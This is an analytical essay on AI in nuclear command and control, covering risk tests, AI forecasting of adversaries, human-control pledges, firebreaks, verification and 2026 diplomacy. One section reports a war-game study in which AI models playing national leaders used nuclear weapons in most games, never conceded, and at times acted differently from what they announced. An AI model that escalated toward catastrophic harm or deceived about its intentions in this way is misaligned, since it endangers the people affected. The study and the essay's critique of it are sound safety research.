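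Lowther and McGiffin's proposal went further than the Soviet Union's Perimeter, the "dead hand" system that was meant to work if a strike destroyed the leadership in Moscow. As Klare describes it, Perimeter alerted launch officers, who then had authority to fire. At the Georgetown conference in 2019, Shanahan answered the proposal with "No. We do not." But he ruled out only the automation of nuclear command. The center he ran kept working toward AI for conventional weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019), and he now fears that those systems could mislead nuclear commanders.

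Removing the need for a fast launch is a better answer than simply refusing to automate. Only missiles in silos need to be launched quickly, since submarines can retaliate later. Lin points out that a country without vulnerable silo-based missiles would not need to launch on warning, which would reduce the danger from a false alarm whether or not AI was involved. Automating the response would protect deterrence against a very unlikely attack, but it would make every false alarm more dangerous.

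US Strategic Command wants something more modest. Cotton said in October 2024 that AI could give leaders more "decision space", according to TechSpot. If software cut the time needed to confirm a warning from five minutes to two, for example, the president would have three more minutes to think. Klare gives this benefit too little weight in his chapter. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* quotes Air Force Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara as promising that the president will always make the decision.

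Cotton also called for research into cascading effects, unexpected behavior and the indirect entry of AI into nuclear decisions. Shanahan's list a year later was almost the same. Their main disagreement is over whether to go ahead before anyone understands these risks.

Lin tries to separate good uses from bad ones. He considers an application less risky if it meets one or more of six conditions:

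- Mistakes have small consequences.
- Companies already do something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- Someone can check the output against a clear truth.
- The rest of the system can work without it.
- Safeguards exist against the worst failures.

By this test, AI is well suited to predicting when a missile part will wear out and poorly suited to choosing targets in the middle of a battle. Lin also sees uses that would strengthen human control, such as software that alerts a human reviewer to possible problems among people with access to nuclear weapons. His test gives no single score, so officials could still argue about a use that meets three conditions and fails the other three, but it is more useful than asking whether AI belongs in nuclear command at all.

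### An AI forecast of China's response

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, wants to use AI for a harder task, anticipating an enemy's reactions. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) agrees that no computer should decide on nuclear use. But he says that nuclear strategy is about anticipating those reactions, and that if AI can do this better than people, it would be irresponsible not to use it. Commanders would treat its estimate as "a single input" among others.

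In his example, the United States destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. A model draws on profiles of Chinese leaders, the forces on each side, China's assumed aims and how much each side has at stake. It then estimates the chances of four responses:

| Chinese response | Probability |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
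| No response | 20% |
| Nuclear strike on the US base in Guam | 10% |
| Nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

These figures are made up, but they show what the tool would offer. The last two rows together give a 12 percent chance of nuclear attack, or about one in eight. A planner who had called nuclear retaliation "unlikely" would have to say whether that meant one in eight or one in 100, and whether the base was worth the risk.

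The four figures add up to 100 percent, so the model assigns zero probability to a cyberattack on American satellites or a nuclear strike on a carrier at sea. Someone has to choose which responses to list, and that choice may matter as much as the percentages.

Checking the figures is harder still. Weather forecasters make thousands of forecasts, so they can check whether it rained on about 10 percent of the days for which they gave a 10 percent chance. But no country has destroyed a Chinese naval base on Hainan. Even if the United States did so and China held back its nuclear weapons, this would hardly test the model. Peters's model would have given that outcome an 88 percent chance, while a rival model that put the nuclear risk at 1 percent would have given it a 99 percent chance. It would take about 25 such crises in a row without nuclear use to favor the rival by 20 to one. If Peters's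 model were right, about three of those 25 crises would lead to nuclear use.

Analysts could run weaker checks. They could test the model on past crises, though a language model's training data probably includes how those crises ended. They could reword the question and see whether an estimate of 10 percent becomes 30. They could also score its forecasts of routine Chinese behavior, such as responses to naval patrols, but a good record there might not carry over to a war. Peters's proposal does poorly on Lin's test because the stakes are very high and there is no clear truth to check the answer against. Lin also specifically warns against using AI to determine intent. The proposal does better if planners use the model months before a war, when they have time to question the result.

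Peters's case depends on the AI predicting better than human experts, and without a test nobody could establish that it does. The lack of a test does not show that people would do better, because the experts can't prove their own estimates right either. Companies may not wait for proof. The New Republic reports that an AI firm advised by the retired general Stanley McChrystal bills itself as better at predicting the future of nuclear warfare.

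### What happened when AI models played each other

Peters cites a King's College London war-game study in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated conflicts. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) describes the experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once.

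On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew. Twelve games had a deadline.

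| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, as Peters says. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage for games in which both sides made nuclear threats, so the two results are easy to confuse. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident pushed a lesser nuclear action to the top of the scale, and Gemini chose it once. No model made a concession, although eight of the options allowed one.

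The forecasts are more relevant to Peters's proposal than the 95 percent figure. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of only 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Near a deadline, models' forecasts could be badly wrong. One turn before the end of a game it was winning, Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration at most, citing GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. A model that had predicted Chinese leaders' decisions well for years could fail in the same way once those leaders thought they were about to lose.

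The games are also relevant to the flash war. When Claude played against itself, one side described an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" but still escalated sharply.

The study has serious limits as a guide to real crises. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. The prompts described some leaders as inclined to take risks and told some that their opportunity might not come again, which would encourage aggression in anyone trying to win. No people played the same games, so there is no human rate to compare with the 95 percent. Developers have also released much stronger models since. Most importantly, the models acted as leaders, a role that Payne says nobody proposes to give them, and they predicted the behavior of other models. A closer test of Peters's idea would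 measure how well an AI predicted the moves of experienced officials playing the Chinese side.

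## Human control and restraint: from the 2023 framework to Kimball's 2026 proposals

Payne's models played national leaders, the one role that most nuclear-armed governments have said they will keep for people. The Arms Control Association thinks this promise leaves too much out. Its remedy in 2023 was Klare's broad plan for restraining all the new technologies, but by 2026 Kimball was asking for specific limits on AI in nuclear operations.

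### The 2023 framework

In the last chapter of *Assessing the Dangers*, Klare argues that no single treaty is likely to cover technologies as varied as drones, hypersonic missiles and malware. Relations between the major powers were also too poor for big agreements. He therefore proposes a "framework strategy" that starts with the easiest measures and works up to binding ones:

1. **Awareness-building.** Campaigners and researchers explain the dangers to officials and the public. Klare's models include the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and a series of German Foreign Ministry conferences.
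2. **Unofficial talks.** Scientists and arms control experts from rival countries meet in neutral places, and former officials join them later. Pugwash, an organization that has long arranged such meetings, held one on hypersonic weapons in Geneva in December 2019.
3. **Unilateral and joint steps.** A state could separate its nuclear command systems from its conventional ones, or find a way to signal that its hypersonic missiles carry only conventional warheads.
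4. **Strategic stability talks.** Officials, officers and technical experts learn how the other side sees the risks. They might begin with a common dictionary of terms.
5. **Agreements.** Governments make nonbinding pledges first and sign treaties once they trust each other more.

Klare's first priority for the treaties is a ban on attacking another state's nuclear command systems with cyberweapons or missiles. He also wants measures to stop drone swarms from attacking submarines and mobile missiles, and strict limits on decision-support software.

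Klare (2020), in *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, put strategic stability talks ahead of unilateral measures. The 2023 version reverses this order, probably because President Biden had suspended the US-Russian talks after the invasion of Ukraine. The two governments had agreed in September 2021 to set up a working group that could have discussed these technologies, but it had not met when the 2023 report came out.

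The early steps depend on officials accepting limits once they understand the dangers, but Klare himself describes officials who are already deeply anxious about these technologies and adopt them anyway, citing a rival's progress. More awareness would not remove that motive. The unilateral steps are more promising because a state that separates its command systems makes a misunderstanding less likely whether or not its rivals do the same.

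### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a July 2026 fact sheet, collects governments' promises about human control. Three of the main statements were for review conferences of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT).

| Date | Statement | Key wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | US, British and French paper for the NPT conference | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Which actions are critical |
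| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Warning, planning and advice |
| 2024 | US defense act for fiscal 2025 | "Positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | How the president reaches a decision |
| December 2025 | UN resolution 80/23 | "Human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems | What counts as control, and who checks |
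| May 2026 | US report to the NPT conference | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" decisions | How many steps need a human |
| May 2026 | Russian report to the NPT conference | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" | Which decisions, and at what stage |

The differences matter in practice. Suppose software filters satellite data, reports to the president that 40 missiles are on their way and offers three responses, and the president picks one. This would satisfy the Biden-Xi statement, since a person made the decision, and the American law too if officers then carried out the order. It might break the 2022 promise, because filtering the data is surely critical to "informing" the decision. But Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that governments have yet to specify which actions must stay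 under human control.

They have not agreed on what control means either. A machine with a human "in the loop" cannot act until someone approves, while one with a human "on the loop" acts unless someone stops it. A tired officer with ten minutes to respond to a warning might easily fail to stop the machine.

The American wording may have become weaker. Biden's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 report keeps "informing and executing" but drops the reference to all critical actions. A loose reading would require only one officer somewhere in the chain. The omission may be only a drafter's shortcut, but without an agreed definition nobody can rule out the loose reading.

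Russia's statement is a step forward, since Su and colleagues found in October 2025 that Moscow had no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. But it is still so vague that Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand", would arguably satisfy it, because officers rather than computers would have launched the missiles. Russia also opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that it has no clear legal definition.

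The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has the broadest scope. It demands human control over the whole command system, including any AI in it, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. The assembly passed it on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported a similar committee vote in November, 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions.

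No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. According to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first, while the United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Their objection has some merit, because the only benefits the text mentions concern disarmament. But all three had promised human control in 2022. They seem to accept the principle as long as other countries don't define it or ask how they apply it.

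### Why Kimball wants more

*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) called the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but clearly insufficient, because it cannot prevent every kind of accident that might arise from AI in nuclear command or targeting. In September, Kimball added that the principle lacked rules and any way to hold people accountable.

Some governments without nuclear weapons object to the principle of human control. According to Su and colleagues, officials from these governments worried that promising it might legitimize a human decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States wanted these governments to support its 2023 declaration on military AI, so it left out a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's November 2024 issue brief mistakenly said the declaration recommended keeping humans in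 the loop. Kimball's speech corrected the mistake.

Kimball gave the speech on July 14, 2026, to the assembly of Nobel laureates near Rome. His September editorial for the Arms Control Association is shorter and less detailed.

| Proposal | July speech | September editorial |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons | Through coordinated action or a binding agreement | The same, "ideally" binding |
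| Automated firebreaks in command systems | States must commit to installing them | States could hold technical talks on them |
| Early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority | Included | Not mentioned |
| No AI in selecting nuclear targets | Included | Not mentioned |
| Deterring nuclear attack as the sole purpose of nuclear weapons | Included | Included |
| A move away from prompt-launch postures | Included | Included |
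| Regular reports on AI in nuclear operations | To a standing group of government experts | By military officials, with no recipient named |
| Independent audits | Not mentioned | Included |
| Binding rules on human oversight of autonomous weapons | Included | Not mentioned |

In the speech, Kimball also called for national legislation, because a new government can easily change a policy or an executive order. He presented these proposals alongside older disarmament goals, including a freeze on the number of missile launchers and bombers.

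Physical disconnection would leave warning software with no electronic link to the systems that launch missiles, so a person would have to relay the information. A false alarm could not then trigger a launch directly, but a president could still order one in response to it. The ban on AI in target selection addresses part of that second danger. It would cover war plans drawn up in peacetime and "adaptive" targeting, in which commanders choose new targets during a war. It would also rule out some of the uses that supporters of AI decision support find most attractive.

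### Where the proposals came from

Kimball's speech draws heavily on Klare's chapter on nuclear command. He uses the same quotation from the 2021 National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence about finding and hitting targets faster. He also gives the same warning about commanders who receive a menu of responses from an algorithm, and defines automation bias in almost the same words, including "stressed-out decision-makers". At the end, he thanks Klare and Xiaodon Liang for research that "very much informed" the speech.

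The idea of firebreaks predates Kimball's speech. The 2021 commission suggested that the United States, Russia and China could agree to build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems, to stop machines from escalating a conflict without human intervention. Klare reported this idea in 2023, along with Scharre's circuit breakers. In his speech, Kimball uses "tripwires" and "firebreaks" for the same safeguard.

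The meaning of "firebreak" in the association's work changed between 2023 and 2026. In the 2023 report, Klare used it for the political barrier between conventional and nuclear war, which Cold War treaties had helped to maintain and new weapons were eroding. In the association's November 2024 brief, Klare and Liang used it more narrowly, for the separation they wanted between early-warning systems and the systems that authorize nuclear use, with a human passing information between them. By 2026 Kimball was using it for an automated block inside the command system.

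Firebreaks are easier to engineer for some actions than for others. A system can block a launch order that lacks a code from an authorized person, and nuclear weapons already have locks that work this way. But Kimball wants firebreaks to stop any AI-enabled action "leading to" nuclear escalation. If an AI recommends a conventional strike on a radar that also serves nuclear forces, the firebreak has to detect the danger. That requires knowledge of the enemy's systems and fears, and the kind of judgment that Klare doubted machines could make. A simpler rule would require human approval for every strike on certain types of target, though someone would still have to decide which types.

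Klare's framework does not include Kimball's proposals on sole purpose and prompt launch, or the audits. The reporting proposal builds on the UN resolution but goes further, since the resolution only urges states to share information voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

Kimball's 2026 proposals leave out the 2023 framework's limits on hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks. He still lists a cyberattack on shared command systems among the dangers, but offers no specific remedy. The omission is a loss because attacks on entangled systems are central to Klare's argument. Better control of a country's own AI would do little to calm its leaders if an enemy missile had just destroyed their main radar.

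### Can anyone check?

Analysts can count missile silos from satellite images, but they cannot see what software a command center runs. Klare acknowledged in 2020 that AI and cyber operations are harder to count and monitor than missiles, though he left the point out of the 2023 version of the chapter. Secrecy makes the problem worse. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, from the Federation of American Scientists, warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's nuclear weapons. Even basic terms are also defined differently: according to Su and colleagues, NC3 in China refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American term also covers planning and decision-making.

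For cyberattacks, Klare drew on James Acton's case for a pledge not to attack nuclear command systems. Acton argued that such a pledge "would not be verifiable in the traditional sense" but would be enforceable, because each state could detect an intrusion and retaliate. Enforcement works only if the victim finds the malware and identifies the culprit, and retaliation in a crisis could start the escalation that the pledge was meant to prevent.

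Acton's answer does not work for most of Kimball's proposals. A cyberattack leaves traces in the victim's own network, but if Russia used AI to choose nuclear targets, the traces would be in Moscow, and the United States might never see them. Kimball refers readers to a December 2025 article in the association's journal by José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender, whose title offers a solution to an AI-induced "transparency paradox" in nuclear command. A government that revealed enough about its warning software to prove that people controlled it might also show an enemy how to deceive the software.

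Reports and audits could get around part of this problem. An audit by a country's own cleared experts could find faults, though it would do little to reassure rivals. States could also describe their procedures, such as who has to approve a change in alert level, without revealing code. Su and colleagues suggest regulating behavior instead of technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1972 agreement on naval incidents. Other countries can see a drone approaching a missile base without knowing what software controls it.

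Perry World House is more hopeful than most about agreements on AI. Its researchers argue that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would not go out of date within months. They add that much of the technology is commercial, so many of its testing standards are already public and governments could refer to them without exposing secret programs.

An agreement that nobody can verify may still be worth having if cheating brings little benefit. A government that secretly connected its warning software to its missiles would risk starting a war by mistake, so governments have less reason to cheat on that rule than on a limit on missiles. The ban on AI in targeting is more fragile, because a military that thought AI gave it better plans would be tempted to keep using it.

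The proposal to end prompt launch would probably do the most good, because it would make false alarms less dangerous with or without AI. Rivals could verify some versions of it, such as storing warheads away from their missiles. But Su and colleagues find that states seem to be holding on to prompt-launch postures more firmly, and a retired Chinese missile officer has said that China could retaliate before an enemy's warheads landed.

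A sole-purpose doctrine would help less with false alarms, since a leader who believed a nuclear attack was under way could still respond. It would mainly rule out nuclear retaliation for a conventional strike or a cyberattack, including one on nuclear command systems. That is directly relevant to Klare's scenario, as long as the other side believes the promise. American policy is moving the other way. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was planning new guidance that would give tactical nuclear weapons a greater role.

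### The Rome Declaration and the Trump-Xi summit

Two days after Kimball's speech, the same assembly adopted the Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace. More than 200 people took part, including Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders. They called for a treaty to prohibit "the reckless integration of artificial intelligence" into nuclear command, control and launch systems. They also asked for meaningful human control, more time for decisions, better crisis communications and "fail-safe reviews", in which states check how vulnerable their nuclear forces are to unauthorized control or manipulation by AI.

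Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network welcomed the declaration but doubted that a treaty should come first. AI is already part of intelligence work, military planning and cyber operations, so governments cannot count and eliminate it as they can warheads. Gryazin would begin with voluntary measures, including exchanging national principles on human control, giving notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, and setting up communication procedures for AI incidents. This is close to Klare's gradual approach.

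Gryazin also gives a clearer minimum standard for human control than any of the governments do. His standard is that decision-makers must know when an AI has produced an assessment, be able to question its assumptions, and have the authority and time to disregard it. An exercise could test each of these conditions. By contrast, the proposed treaty uses the word "reckless", which would let almost any government sign and say that its own use of AI was careful. Kimball's September editorial uses the same word, though his specific proposals make its meaning clearer.

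In that editorial, Kimball asked Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to use their September summit in Washington to start talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. They met on September 24. Xi urged AI safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that the summit launched a bilateral dialogue on AI. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

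The incident channel is close to one of Gryazin's suggestions, and it could be useful if an AI system malfunctioned during a crisis. The leaders do not seem to have agreed on anything about AI in nuclear command. The White House said that Trump had argued for three-way nuclear arms control talks with Russia and China, but the Chinese account did not mention this. Klare had suggested a common dictionary as a starting point for talks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced one shared term, "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but this does not define human control.

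In an October editorial, Kimball (2026) called the summit "another missed opportunity" and wrote that the major nuclear powers were not holding high-level talks on reducing the nuclear threat. Mid-level officials from the five NPT nuclear powers were still meeting, and he proposed that the five begin negotiating a binding declaration on human control and best practices for reducing the risks of AI in nuclear and other military systems.
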